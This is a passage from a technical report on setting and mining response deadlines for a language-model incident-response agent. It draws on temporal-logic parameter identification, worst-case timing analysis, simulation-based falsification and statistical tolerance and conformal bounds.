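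Deciding whether the system can win for some x takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, just as it does for games with ordinary LTL formulas. The 2011 paper gave a doubly exponential algorithm for finding the smallest x, but the algorithm in the journal version of *Optimal Bounds in Parametric LTL Games* (Zimmermann, 2013) is triply exponential. The journal version also shows that the smallest x can itself be doubly exponential.

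The 2011 paper gives an explicit bound that is sufficient whenever any bound is. The paging rule has seven distinct subformulas in the paper's notation, and for a formula of that size the bound is more than 2^(2^600) steps, which is too large to use as a deadline. The bound covers every formula of that size, and a single request-and-response rule needs far fewer steps. If a controller can guarantee a response at all, it can do so without returning to the same position while the alert is pending, so it needs no more steps than the game has positions. The general bound is useful to algorithm designers, who can use it to decide when a search can stop.

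Accepting an approximate answer makes the problem easier. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (Tentrup, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2015) saves one exponential in running time by computing a bound at most twice the best one. The controller also switches a signal on and off. Each phase of the signal lasts at most k steps, and each response has to come before the signal has changed twice. This guarantees a response within 2k steps, and an ordinary LTL algorithm can check the conditions. A factor of two is good enough for many purposes, but the agent's range is narrower. If the best guarantee were 17 minutes, the method might return anything up to 34. A result of 30 would leave the team unsure whether any deadline up to 24 was possible.

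Tentrup and colleagues tested their program on arbiters, which are controllers that grant requests for up to ten resources, one at a time. With nine or more resources, even the existing tool for ordinary LTL didn't finish within 100 minutes. Tighter deadlines also required larger controllers. In a case with six resources, two of which needed prompt grants, the smallest controllers that guaranteed a grant within 6, 4 and 2 steps had 6, 8 and 12 states, respectively. Methods at this scale could help design the small scheduler that decides which incident the agent handles next, but they can't design the language model inside the agent.

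### What caps do for a language-model agent

A finite model of an agent has to describe the software around the language model. The language model can choose any permitted action at each turn, so a worst-case analysis must assume that it always chooses the slowest. If the number of turns is unlimited, the finite model contains a loop in which the agent keeps querying logs and never sends a page, so no deadline is guaranteed to be met. A worst-case response time exists only if there are limits on both the number of turns and the duration of each call, or a single time limit on the whole run.

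An uncapped loop can end with probability 1 and still have no deadline that it is sure to meet. *Asymptotic behaviour in temporal logic*, by Asarin, Blockelet and colleagues, shows the difference with an infinite random sequence in which an event p occurs infinitely often with probability 1. For any fixed t, the sequence also contains, with probability 1, a gap between occurrences that is longer than t. Suppose the agent retries a page until it gets through, and each attempt has an independent one in ten chance of failing. It needs 1.1 attempts on average, and only one page in ten billion needs more than ten, but no fixed number of attempts is enough for every page the agent will ever send.

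Caps are timeouts, so they guarantee that the agent stops but not that it responds. The agent could use all three tool calls on log queries and stop at minute 17 without paging anyone. The 17-minute calculation assumed that the third tool call was the page, but a language model may not follow that plan.

The team can close this gap by using ordinary code, not the language model, to guarantee the page. The code starts a timer when the alert opens and pages the engineer at minute 17 unless the agent has already paged or closed the incident. With two attempts of 2 minutes each, this page arrives by minute 21, so the usable range for the deadline shrinks to 21 to 24 minutes. The timer could start the page as late as minute 20 and still meet a deadline of 24. The trace should record whether the agent or the timer sent the page, because the timer would satisfy the requirement in every incident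 even if the agent never did anything.

### Services with no known bound

The timer still relies on the paging service, and no cap can make a remote service respond. When an attempt reaches its cap, the agent stops waiting without confirming whether the page failed or is still on its way.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies this kind of uncertainty in computers that must agree on a decision even when some of them fail. Partial synchrony lies between a synchronous system, which has a fixed, known limit on how long messages take, and an asynchronous system, which has no limit. Either a limit exists but nobody knows it in advance, or the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment onward. The second version fits a paging service that normally delivers within 30 seconds but may be in the middle of an outage of unknown length.

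Neither version gives the company a worst case to use in its calculation. The unknown limit could be longer than 24 minutes, and so could the outage. A contract that promises delivery of 99.9 per cent of pages within 30 seconds doesn't provide a worst case either, because one page in a thousand may take any length of time.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed that a system can be correct without knowing the limit. If enough of the computers work properly, their algorithms never produce conflicting decisions, however long messages take, and they reach a decision once the limit holds.

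The company can borrow the idea by making sure that a mistaken timeout does little damage. If no one acknowledges the first page within a few minutes, the software can page a second engineer through a different provider, with the same incident number on both pages. The second provider helps only if it doesn't depend on the same network as the first. If the first page was merely slow, the only harm is that two engineers respond when one was enough. A second database restart could do more damage by interrupting the recovery from the first, so the agent should check the state of the database before it treats a timeout as a failure. Some systems also adjust their timeouts to the delays they measure, which makes their deadlines depend on the situation.

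### Attaching a probability to the worst case

On a processor with caches and other shared hardware, the absolute worst case can be very hard to calculate, and a safe estimate may be far longer than any run takes in practice. Engineers of embedded systems can instead use probabilistic worst-case execution time, which replaces the single bound with a curve. For each probability, the curve gives a time that a run exceeds with at most that probability.

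One way to estimate the curve is to measure many runs, divide them into blocks of, say, 100, and keep only the longest time from each block. Under certain conditions, the maxima of large blocks follow one family of distributions, much as averages tend towards the normal distribution. The engineer fits a member of this family to the measured maxima and reads off the time that only one run in a million should exceed. Ten thousand measured runs contain almost no direct evidence about an event that rare, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

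It also depends on the runs being independent, or nearly so, and coming from the same distribution. Measurement conditions must be at least as demanding as those in service. Engineers can work towards this on a processor they control, for example by making the cache's behaviour random. The company has no such control over its model provider's servers.

The answer can depend heavily on whether timeouts are independent. Suppose each attempt at a tool call has a one in a hundred chance of timing out. If timeouts are independent, the first attempts at all three calls time out in one run in a million. If a single network fault causes all three, they time out together in one run in a hundred, which is ten thousand times as often. Critical alerts make this worse, because the outage that triggered the alert may also be slowing down the tools. Measurements from quiet days would miss this slowdown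 and would be out of date as soon as the provider changed the model.

Even so, a probabilistic estimate can help when the range is empty. With an engineer who needs 25 minutes, the latest safe time was 14 minutes and the absolute worst case was 17. If measurements support an estimate that only one healthy run in ten thousand takes more than 13 minutes, the team could set d to 14 and accept an occasional false alarm. If the estimate is too optimistic, the engineers will get more unnecessary pages, but the orders will still be safe because the 14 came from the backward calculation and the monitor pages the engineer when the deadline expires.

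Using a percentile instead of a worst case is much more dangerous for the engineer's time than for the agent's. If the engineer finishes within 25 minutes in only 99 of 100 incidents, a page sent at the latest safe time can still lead to lost orders in the remaining one, and the monitor will show no fault in the agent.

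## How is a deadline mined from recorded runs?

A worst-case calculation needs a design with a cap on every step. A team that has no such caps, or wants to know how its agent behaves in practice, can instead write the paging rule as a template with the deadline d left open and fit it to recorded runs. The mined deadline reflects whatever the agent did in those runs, so if one of them was a slow failure that nobody noticed, the deadline will allow the same failure again.

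### The set of values that fit

*Parametric identification of temporal properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) introduced the usual language for such templates, parametric signal temporal logic (PSTL), which is STL with some of the numbers left open. A magnitude parameter stands for a threshold, such as the 2 in "the error rate is above 2 per cent", and a timing parameter stands for a time bound, such as d. Filling in the parameters turns the template into an ordinary formula that is true or false of a trace.

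The validity domain of a template φ on a trace x is the set of all parameter values v that make it true:

D(x, φ) = {v : x satisfies φ with v filled in}

Suppose a trace contains one alert, which the agent answers after 7 minutes. The validity domain of G(p → F≤d q) is then d ≥ 7. If the agent takes 12 minutes to answer an alert in a second trace, the domain for that trace is d ≥ 12. The formula must hold on both traces, so the joint domain is the intersection, d ≥ 12.

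A deadline of a thousand minutes is also in this domain, but it is too loose to be useful. Asarin and colleagues point out that the traces are all positive examples, since they are recorded from what the system did. With no examples of what the system can't do, it is natural to look for the smallest values in the domain, which give the strongest formula that the traces satisfy. For the paging rule, this is the tight value, the smallest deadline that every given trace meets.

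### Finding the tight value

A parameter has positive polarity if raising it makes the formula easier to satisfy, and negative polarity if raising it makes this harder. The deadline d has positive polarity, since raising it never turns the paging rule from true to false. A binary search can therefore discard half of the remaining values after each test.

Take ten recorded runs in which the incident-response agent needed 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13 and 19 minutes to respond. The team looks for a deadline in whole minutes and has checked that 32 works and 0 doesn't. The search then makes five tests:

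| Value tested | Runs that break the rule | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | the 19-minute run | 17 to 32 |
| 24 | none | 17 to 24 |
| 20 | none | 17 to 20 |
| 18 | the 19-minute run | 19 to 20 |
| 19 | none | 19 |

The tight value is 19 minutes, the longest delay in the list, so this example doesn't need a search. The search becomes useful when the template has more conditions and the answer is no longer a single number in the log. It only needs a program that can check an ordinary formula against the traces, and 20 tests are enough to pick one value out of a million.

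Only the slowest run affects the result. The other nine could all have taken one minute and the tight value would still be 19, so its reliability depends on how many runs the team has seen (see the next section). If these runs came from the agent whose caps gave a worst case of 17 minutes, the 19-minute run would prove that an assumption behind that figure was wrong. Perhaps two alerts overlapped. A deadline of 19 would still leave the engineer enough time, because the latest safe time in that example was 24 minutes, but the mining algorithm has no information about that limit.

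Some templates have no polarity. The rule "page no earlier than s and no later than s + 5 minutes after the alert" has s at both ends of its interval. For a run with a delay of 12 minutes, any s from 7 to 12 passes, and smaller or larger values fail. If a binary search starts with a failed test, the result doesn't show whether to raise or lower s. In *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) prove that no algorithm can decide for every PSTL template whether it has a polarity. In practice they use an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It settled each of their four sample templates in 0.13 seconds or less. One of them had a polarity even though the unknown was at both ends of an interval, which simpler rules based on the formula's syntax would have missed.

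### A second unknown

The company may care less about the agent's response than about whether the repair lasts. If w means that the service is working, the template

G(p → F≤d G≤h w)

requires the service, within d minutes of an alert, to begin a working period of at least h minutes. Here d has positive polarity and h has negative polarity, because a longer working period is harder to achieve.

In an example run, the alert opens at minute 0 and the agent restarts the service three times. The service works from minute 5 to minute 9, from minute 12 to minute 22, and from minute 30 until the recording ends at minute 90. This run has no single tight deadline. With a deadline of 5 minutes, the template can require a working period of at most 4 minutes. With a deadline of 12 minutes it can require up to 10, and with a deadline of 30 it can require up to 60. Deadlines between these values don't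 raise the limit, so a deadline of 11 minutes still allows a required working period of at most 4 minutes.

The three pairs (5, 4), (12, 10) and (30, 60) form a Pareto front, so at each pair the team can tighten one parameter only by loosening the other. The validity domain consists of these pairs and every pair that loosens one of them with a later deadline, a shorter working period, or both. Adding runs can change the front. If the service in a second run recovers at minute 8 and keeps working for more than an hour, (5, 4) doesn't fit that run, so (8, 4) replaces it. The other two pairs remain.

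An algorithm can choose among the pairs only if someone specifies what matters. If the company considers a service repaired only after 10 minutes of normal operation, the pair to use is (12, 10). A team that hasn't thought about h might choose (5, 4) because 5 is the smallest deadline, and would then count a service that fails again after 4 minutes as repaired.

### Exact and approximate answers

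Asarin and colleagues tested their methods on a similar template with a third unknown, the threshold θ:

G(x ≥ θ → F≤d G≤h x < θ)

Whenever the signal x reaches θ, it must drop below θ within d and stay there for h. The full signal had 1,024 samples, and shorter versions of it kept only some of them.

The researchers' exact method translates the formula into inequalities. "Eventually" becomes "there is a later time such that", and "always" becomes "for all later times". A standard procedure called quantifier elimination then removes these phrases one by one, until only inequalities between the parameters remain. With 8 samples, this took 3 seconds and produced 4,219 inequalities. With 16, it took about 84 seconds and produced 37,709. With 32, it still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped it after 10 minutes.

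The cause is nesting, since in the worst case each temporal operator inside another squares the number of inequalities. With 16 samples and three nested operators, there can be 16⁸ inequalities, or more than four billion. A simpler template with a single "always" was still manageable with 256 samples, although it took over six minutes. The researchers used a general-purpose elimination tool without tuning it to the problem, so an exact method might be faster than these times suggest.

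Their approximate method extends binary search to several parameters. It fills in one combination of values, checks the resulting formula against the trace, and uses polarity to infer the results for other combinations. In the run with three restarts, a successful test of (12, 10) means (15, 10) and (12, 6) also work. A failed test of (11, 10) rules out (9, 10) and (11, 20). A strip of undecided combinations separates those known to work from those known to fail, and the method picks each test to narrow that strip. It stops when the strip is as thin as the user asked for.

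With this search, Asarin and colleagues approximated the front for all three parameters on the full signal of 1,024 samples. The time for one test grows in proportion to the trace's length, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which is a good reason to leave only one or two numbers open in a template.

### Carrying the valid values through the trace

The algorithm in *Efficient parametric identification for STL* (Bakhirkin, Ferrere and Maler, 2018) works through the formula from the inside out and computes, for each part, how the set of valid parameter values changes over time, much as an ordinary monitor computes when each part is true or false. This avoids both the search and the elimination.

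Suppose that, under the paging rule, an alert opens at 09:00 and the agent pages at 09:07. The innermost part with a parameter is F≤d q, "a response comes within d minutes". It is true for d ≥ 7 at 09:00, for d ≥ 6 at 09:01, and so on down to d ≥ 0 at 09:07. The next part, p → F≤d q, applies only when an alert opens, so its set is d ≥ 7 at 09:00 and contains every d at all other times. The outer G requires the rule to hold throughout, so the algorithm intersects the sets for all times, which leaves d ≥ 7. This is the whole validity domain, and the algorithm finds it without guessing values of d.

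Bakhirkin and colleagues report that the approach can work well in practice. Time bounds seem to have been the harder part. *Towards Fast Parametric Identification for STL* (2018), an abstract from the same year, describes a working algorithm for finding thresholds in signals that change in steps, but lists time parameters as ongoing work.

### Measuring while the agent runs

These methods read a stored trace. *Monitoring Parametric Temporal Logic* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Peled) instead describes a method that updates the tight value as events arrive and then discards the events. It uses the parametric LTL from section 3, but evaluates it on a single run rather than on a model.

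For a request and its response, their monitor keeps two numbers: a counter of how many steps the oldest unanswered request has waited, and the longest wait so far. When a response arrives, the monitor updates the longest wait if the counter is larger, then resets the counter. If the ten incidents happened one after another with delays of 6, 4, 9, 19, 5 and so on, the longest wait would be 6, 6, 9 and then 19, where it would stay. For a trace of a million steps, each number needs about 20 bits.

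The monitor ignores a new request while an older one is pending, because the older one has waited longer and one response satisfies the formula for both. A company that wants to match each page to its own incident needs a separate counter for every open incident. The monitor also counts steps instead of minutes, so measuring a deadline in minutes requires log entries at regular intervals, such as once a minute.

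Templates with alternatives can make it impossible to forget the past. Suppose the agent has to page within x steps or close the incident within y steps, and the team wants the smallest x first and then the smallest y:

G(p → (F≤x page ∨ F≤y close))

In the first incident, the agent pages after 6 steps and closes after 30. In the second, it pages after some number of steps and never closes. If that number is 8, x has to be at least 8, so the first incident also meets the limit and its closing time doesn't matter. If the number is 5, x is 5, the page in the first incident comes too late, and y has to be 30. The monitor therefore can't discard the 30 before it has processed the second incident. Faymonville and colleagues extend this argument to long traces and prove that no monitor whose memory grows only logarithmically with the length of the trace can handle every such formula.

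Their remedy is to change the formula's meaning so that y applies only to alerts that no page ever follows. Memory use then grows logarithmically with the length of the trace again, though exponentially with the size of the formula, which is acceptable for short rules. The drawback is that a prompt closure no longer counts if the agent also sends a page, however late.

If an alert is still open when the trace ends, no value of x makes the formula true, so the monitor returns no result. One recording that stopped early can therefore block the mining of a thousand complete runs, unless the team removes that recording or marks it as censored.

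### Searching for slower runs with a simulator

Recorded runs contain only the incidents that happened, but a team with a simulator can create others. For the incident-response agent, the simulator could be a copy of the company's servers in which engineers inject faults and slow down the tools.

Jin and colleagues developed such a method for car engines and gearboxes, using models in Simulink, a common program for simulating control systems. The method starts with a template and at least one simulated trace. It computes a tight value for the traces it has, then searches for an input that makes the simulated system violate the resulting formula. It adds the trace from any such input to the collection and repeats both steps until the search finds no violation, then returns the last formula.

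With the ten runs of the agent, the first proposed deadline would be 19 minutes. The search then varies the type of fault, the amount of log data and the speed of the tools. If it finds a simulated incident that takes 22 minutes, the proposed deadline rises to 22 minutes. If another few hundred simulated incidents all finish sooner, the mined deadline is 22 minutes.

Parameter values count as "tight" if, for each parameter, some change of at most δ would make the formula false on a known trace. The user sets δ. When there are several parameters, the algorithm minimises or maximises them one at a time in an order the user chooses, which selects one point on the Pareto front. Jin and colleagues asked how long a simulated car needs to reach 100 miles per hour if its engine speed has to stay below a limit. When they optimised time first, they found that the car couldn't do it within 12.2 seconds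 while staying below 4,997 revolutions per minute. When they optimised engine speed first, the figures were 49.9 seconds and 3,682 revolutions per minute. Both results describe the same gearbox, so someone who saw only one could badly misjudge how fast the car is.

The search for a counterexample takes most of the time. It relies on a robustness value, which measures how far a trace is from breaking a formula. For "the speed never exceeds 120", the robustness value is the smallest value of 120 minus the speed over the trace, and a negative result means a violation. The search starts from several random inputs and changes each step by step to push the value below zero.

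This works poorly when the formula is about discrete states. Jin and colleagues wanted the shortest time that the gearbox stays in second gear after shifting into it. Small changes to the input often leave the sequence of gears the same, so the robustness value doesn't change and can't guide the search. The mined time, for which the search found no counterexample, was 1.05 seconds with 5 random starting points, 0.1367 seconds with 100, and 0.0586 seconds with 1,000.

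An agent's trace consists almost entirely of discrete events, so this kind of robustness value doesn't show that a run that pages after 18 minutes is closer to missing a 19-minute deadline than one that pages after 4. For a simple response rule, the team can avoid this problem by searching for the longest delay instead.

The number of simulations is a bigger obstacle. The last of the three gearbox searches used 1,246 simulations and took about ten minutes. The ten recorded incidents lasted 8.8 minutes on average, so simulating 1,246 incidents one after another at normal speed would take more than a week, and the team would have to pay for every call to the language model. Better search strategies help somewhat. Chen, Sabato and Kong (2018), in *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, keep Jin and colleagues' loop but use a statistical model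 of earlier results to choose each new simulation. In their two case studies, this method outperformed the alternatives by 30 to 40 per cent on average.

A failed attempt to mine a deadline can reveal a bug. Jin and colleagues applied their method to an industrial model of a diesel engine's air system, with more than 4,000 components, to find how soon the pressure settles after a change. After four rounds, the mined time had moved almost to the end of the simulation and the pressure was still swinging by more than the tolerance. The designers confirmed that this was a bug, caused by a wrong value in a lookup table. More than 100,000 simulations of a corrected model produced no such behaviour. Similarly, if the mined deadline for an agent keeps growing until it reaches the length of the recordings, the likely explanation is that the agent sometimes never responds.

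### Searching for deadlines that are certain to fail

Jin and colleagues' loop returns a formula when its search finds no violation, which does not prove that the system always satisfies the formula. For systems like theirs, which combine continuous physics with discrete modes, the general problem of finding a violation whenever one exists is undecidable.

Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, accept this and report only values they know are wrong. Their program, S-TaLiRo, varies the input and the parameter together. If the simulated run violates the formula, the program scores the attempt by the parameter's value alone. If the run satisfies the formula, a penalty makes the attempt score worse than any violation. The search stops after a user-set number of tests and returns the most extreme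 value at which it found a violation. By polarity, the formula can also be violated at every stricter value.

They tried it on a gearbox model that Ford had published as a challenge, to find how soon the gearbox can shift back into second gear after shifting into first. After about 300 tests, the program had found a case that took roughly 0.43 seconds, so any requirement to wait longer than that was certain to fail. In a run with 1,000 tests, the figure fell to 0.1 seconds. A requirement to wait at least 0.3 seconds would have looked safe after the first search, but the second showed it was wrong. On a much more detailed engine model, 1,000 tests took six hours and showed that the car could leave first gear within 1.29 seconds of entering it.

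Suppose the slowest simulated incident that either method finds takes 22 minutes. Hoxha and colleagues' method then gives 22 minutes as a lower limit on the agent's deadline, since that incident would violate any shorter one. Jin and colleagues' method gives 22 minutes as the proposed deadline, because no run found so far exceeds it. Neither result rules out an undiscovered incident that takes 25 minutes.

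Hoxha and colleagues also ran the two methods on the same engine model to find limits on vehicle speed and engine speed. Their method used 1,000 simulations and took 5.6 hours, while their implementation of the other used 2,386 and took 13.9 hours. They decline to say which gave better values, because only one of the methods returns values that are known to fail.

Their method assumes that the same input always produces the same run, although Hoxha and Fainekos relaxed this assumption in earlier work with other colleagues. A language model that samples its output can take 6 minutes to respond to an incident one time and 15 minutes the next. Simulating each incident only once may miss the slow response, so the team has to repeat each simulation, which multiplies the computation required.

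Proof is possible if the model is simple and the team knows how it works inside. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications* (Sato, An and colleagues, 2024) translates such a model and a formula into a single optimisation problem. Solving it either finds a violation or rules one out, as long as the truth values in the formula change only a limited number of times. The same translation can mine parameters. The paper's models are simple, such as two cars with a position, a speed and an acceleration. For an agent, the method could cover the software that schedules its incidents, but the language model is far outside this class of models.

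### Learning from labelled runs

A survey by Bartocci, Mateis and Nesterini sorts STL mining methods by, among other things, whether they fit only the numbers in a formula or the whole formula, and whether they also use negative examples. Some of the methods cluster traces by behaviour, which matters when one deadline doesn't suit every situation. Negative examples address the basic weakness of the tight value. If somebody has labelled each run as acceptable or failed, the deadline has to let the acceptable runs pass and catch the failed ones, so it can be too loose as well as too tight.

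*On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, September 2026) shows how to learn a complete formula from labelled traces without a template. Metric interval temporal logic is a form of MTL that doesn't allow exact delays such as "after precisely 5 minutes". The paper starts from traces with the same events in the same order but different labels. In its example, a scheduler releases a job that finishes after 3.5 time units in the good trace and after 12.5 in the bad one. A formula about order alone can't separate the two, so the difference has to be in the timing.

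The method compares the time between two events in one trace with the time between the same events in another, and looks for a whole number c that falls between the two values. For the two schedules, c can be any whole number from 4 to 12. The program uses c to build a timed condition, such as "the job finishes within c", and records whether the condition is true at every point of every trace. It adds conditions until every two traces with different labels differ on at least one condition. The time stamps are then no longer needed, and an existing program for learning untimed LTL formulas can learn the formula from the recorded truth values.

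Ho and colleagues prove that this method always finds a formula that separates the two sets of traces, provided that a timed automaton could separate them. The guarantee covers only the labelled traces and doesn't determine which of the separating numbers the formula uses. The program tries only the largest separating number for each pair of events, so the scheduler's job would get a limit of 12 even though 4 fits the two traces equally well.

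The largest limit that separates healthy runs from failing ones is the wrong choice for a safety deadline. In the three runs from section 1, the agent responded after 3 and 12 minutes in the healthy runs and after 14 minutes in the failing one, so that limit is "less than 14 minutes". It sorts all three runs correctly, but a monitor using it would report the failing run at minute 14, when the company had been losing orders since minute 10. The label "failed" doesn't record when the harm began, so to get a useful deadline, the team also has to record that moment and compare it with the mined limit.

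The method is fast on small problems. In its basic configuration, it took under 3 seconds to learn a rule with the same form as the paging rule from 40 good and 40 bad traces of up to 20 events. It took under 0.2 seconds when given the timed part as a template. In a larger test, Ho and colleagues generated traces from a model of a railway crossing and tried to recover the model's time limits. With shorter traces, the conditions the method built included the actual limits of 2, 3, 7 and 12.

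The complete formulas for the crossing were less convincing. They averaged about 37 operators, compared with three in the paging rule, so an engineer would struggle to review one. The best of them misclassified 5.52 per cent of 10,000 new traces. The program for untimed formulas also ran out of time at 300 traces per label unless an extra step first reduced the number of conditions, and that step made the formulas longer and less accurate. A team that already wants a response rule would do better to keep the template and use the labels only to choose d.

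### What an agent log has to contain

Ho and colleagues define a trace as a list of events, each with the time that passed before it. An agent log must record at least this information. Logs without time stamps, like the benchmark runs that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, can support rules about the order of tool calls, but no algorithm can recover a delay in minutes from them.

The log also has to contain the events that the template mentions. For the paging rule, these are the opening of each alert and the page or closure that answers it, both with the incident's identifier. If the log covers only the agent's tool calls, the alert may be missing. Measuring from the agent's first log query instead would make an agent that ignored an alert for ten minutes and then worked quickly appear to have responded at once. Attempted and accepted pages need separate entries, and all time stamps should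 come from the same clock. If the paging service's clock is two minutes behind the alerting system's, every mined deadline will be two minutes too short.

The log has to include alerts that never received a response, together with the time and reason each recording ended. In the ten-run example, dropping every incident still open after 15 minutes would give a tight value of 13 instead of 19. Learning from labels also requires someone to judge each run, and using a simulator requires a record of the conditions, such as the fault and the speed of the tools, so that the team can recreate them.

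A search of arXiv found no work that mines deadlines from the traces of language-model agents. The related paper *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) learns temporal specifications from finite traces whose variables can have any type, and suggests that an agent could improve itself by mining its own traces. Its logic extends LTL with functions on data but not with time bounds. Kamath and colleagues enforce temporal rules on language-model agents, but they start from a specification that someone has already written.

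A team with a good log can mine a deadline despite the missing research, because the search for a tight value doesn't depend on what kind of program produced the trace. Iannillo and colleagues report that the longest of their 875 early fault-free runs took 1,449 seconds. That figure is already a tight value for those runs, although they didn't present it as one.

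## How far can a mined deadline be trusted on new runs?

Asarin and colleagues call tightness and robustness conflicting goals. They are referring to templates without a fixed polarity, which may have no single smallest value. For these, a value deep inside the validity domain can be safer. The paging rule has the same conflict. The slowest response in the ten recorded runs took 19 minutes, so 19 minutes is the tightest deadline they all meet. But a healthy run next week that takes 20 minutes would break the rule. A longer deadline makes this less likely but also gives a failing run more time to go unreported.

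Pursuing robustness alone leads to empty requirements. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, in *TeLEx*, give the example of a car that slows to a speed of 8 within six seconds of starting a turn. If the template is "the speed falls to α or below within six seconds", α = 8 fits with nothing to spare, while α = 1,000 fits with 992 to spare. A program that maximised robustness would choose the 1,000. TeLEx learns only from traces of acceptable behaviour, so it needs another way to rule out such values. It scores a numerical condition with robustness r by

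1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r),

which is negative when the trace breaks the condition, peaks just above r = 0, and then falls. A larger β moves the peak closer to zero. For "eventually", a second factor shrinks as the time window grows, so TeLEx prefers short deadlines. In a simulation of two guards patrolling a grid for 1,000 time steps, it found that they dealt with every intruder within 39.001 steps. That leaves almost no margin for an intruder they take slightly longer to reach.

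Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, learned formulas that describe different kinds of ship movement, then tightened them by moving the thresholds closer to the recorded trajectories. On new trajectories, tightening reduced the share of required formulas that held from 92.4 to 87.3 per cent, or to 75.7 per cent with a weaker penalty for violations during tightening. Wang and colleagues moved only the position thresholds and left the time bounds alone, so these percentages don't carry over to deadlines. The risk for a single deadline can be calculated directly.

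### How often will a new run be slower?

The calculation assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Each of the ten recorded runs and the next one is then equally likely to be the slowest, so the chance that the next run is the slowest is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. In general, the next run's delay exceeds the longest of n recorded delays with probability 1/(n + 1) if no two delays are equal, and with at most that probability if ties are possible.

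By the same reasoning, the slowest of the next m runs exceeds the maximum of the first n with probability m/(n + m). A deadline of 19 minutes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of causing at least one false alarm over the next ten incidents, even if the agent does not change.

The 9 per cent is an average over all the sets of ten runs that the team might have recorded. Its own set may have been unusually quick. To allow for this, let q be the share of future runs that the deadline should cover, and let D be the delay that exactly this share stays within. The maximum of the recorded runs falls below D only if every one of them does. If the runs are independent, this has probability qⁿ, so the maximum covers at least a share q of future runs with confidence

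1 − qⁿ.

For 95 per cent confidence, qⁿ can be at most 0.05, and n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln q:

| Share of future runs covered | Runs needed for 95% confidence in their maximum |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

With only ten runs, the team can be 95 per cent confident that 19 minutes covers 74 per cent of future runs. At four critical alerts a week, it would take almost a year and a half to collect 299 runs and more than 14 years to collect 2,995, and the agent is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

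Statisticians call such a maximum a tolerance limit. McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian (2026), in *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias*, credit the theory to Wilks and a convenient formula for the sample size to Scheffé and Tukey. A team that doesn't want one strange run to set its deadline can use the second-longest delay as the limit instead, but then needs 473 runs rather than 299 for the same 99 per cent.

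*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) shows how such a limit behaves in repeated use, with a simulation of 59 runs whose maximum was about 45. In 1,000 further samples of 59 runs each, the maximum exceeded 45 in 234. This is compatible with the table. If 23.4 per cent of samples of 59 contain a larger value, about one run in 220 exceeds 45, so the limit covered well over 95 per cent of runs, but even a limit with such high coverage can be exceeded often when there are many runs.

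This arithmetic doesn't apply to a formula whose structure also came from the data. When Ho and colleagues learned their railway-crossing formulas from more traces, accuracy on unseen traces didn't always improve. With the longest traces, when they left out the step that reduces the number of conditions, accuracy fell from 84.7 per cent with 25 traces per label to 80.86 per cent with 100.

### A margin from a percentile

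A team with plenty of data can derive a deadline from the false-alarm rate it is willing to accept. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes this practice for calls between services. Engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1 per cent, and set the timeout at the corresponding percentile of measured response times, here the 99.9th. A service that answers a million calls a day has a thousand calls slower than that, so the estimate is reliable.

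The article lists cases where the rule fails. If clients connect over the internet, delays measured at the service leave out much of the delay clients experience. If the 99.9th percentile is close to the median, a slight slowdown can push a large share of calls past the timeout, so Amazon's engineers add padding. In one system, a timeout of about 20 milliseconds worked except just after new software went live, because the first request from each new server also had to set up a secure connection, which took longer than the timeout. An agent could have the same problem if its first query after a restart includes logging in to the database.

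The incident-response agent has only ten runs, too few to estimate the 99.9th percentile. The team could use the 90th instead, since nine of the ten runs finished within 13 minutes. But the next run has a 2/11, or 18 per cent, chance of taking longer than the second-slowest of those ten, nearly double the 10 per cent the team meant to accept.

Some engineers add a fixed percentage to the measured value. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) sets the time bound for a radar system at 5 per cent above the measured 99.9th percentile. The system missed no deadlines in traces of 10,000 frames, but the paper calls the bound probabilistic and warns against reading it as a proof. By the formula 1 − qⁿ, even if the frames were independent, 10,000 without a miss would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 miss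 the deadline. Showing that fewer than one in a million miss it would take about 3 million frames without a miss.

### A conformal bound

Conformal prediction turns the ranking argument into a rule for choosing the deadline. If α is the largest acceptable chance that the next run is late, the deadline is the k-th smallest of the n recorded delays, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For ten runs and α = 10 per cent, k is 9.9 rounded up to 10, so the deadline is the longest delay, 19 minutes. For α = 5 per cent, k is 11, but there are only ten runs, so the method sets the deadline to infinity. A finite deadline requires at least 19 runs for α = 5 per cent, 99 for 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent.

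These numbers are about a third of those in the table because the conformal guarantee is again an average over possible samples. A team that will keep one deadline for a year has more reason to want the 299. Both methods work for any distribution of delays, but they fail when new runs differ systematically from old ones, for example after the provider replaces the language model.

A deadline's average coverage can also hide poor coverage of one group of incidents. If one alert in ten concerns a database and those incidents are the slowest, a deadline that covers 90 per cent of all runs may be too short for every database incident. Wang and colleagues observed this effect in a different task, using conformal prediction to list the classes that a trajectory might belong to, with a target of including the right one 90 per cent of the time. With one cutoff for all seven classes of a synthetic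 dataset, the list included the right class for only 46 per cent of trajectories from the class with the worst coverage. Separate cutoffs raised this to 87.2 per cent, but they require enough runs from every group.

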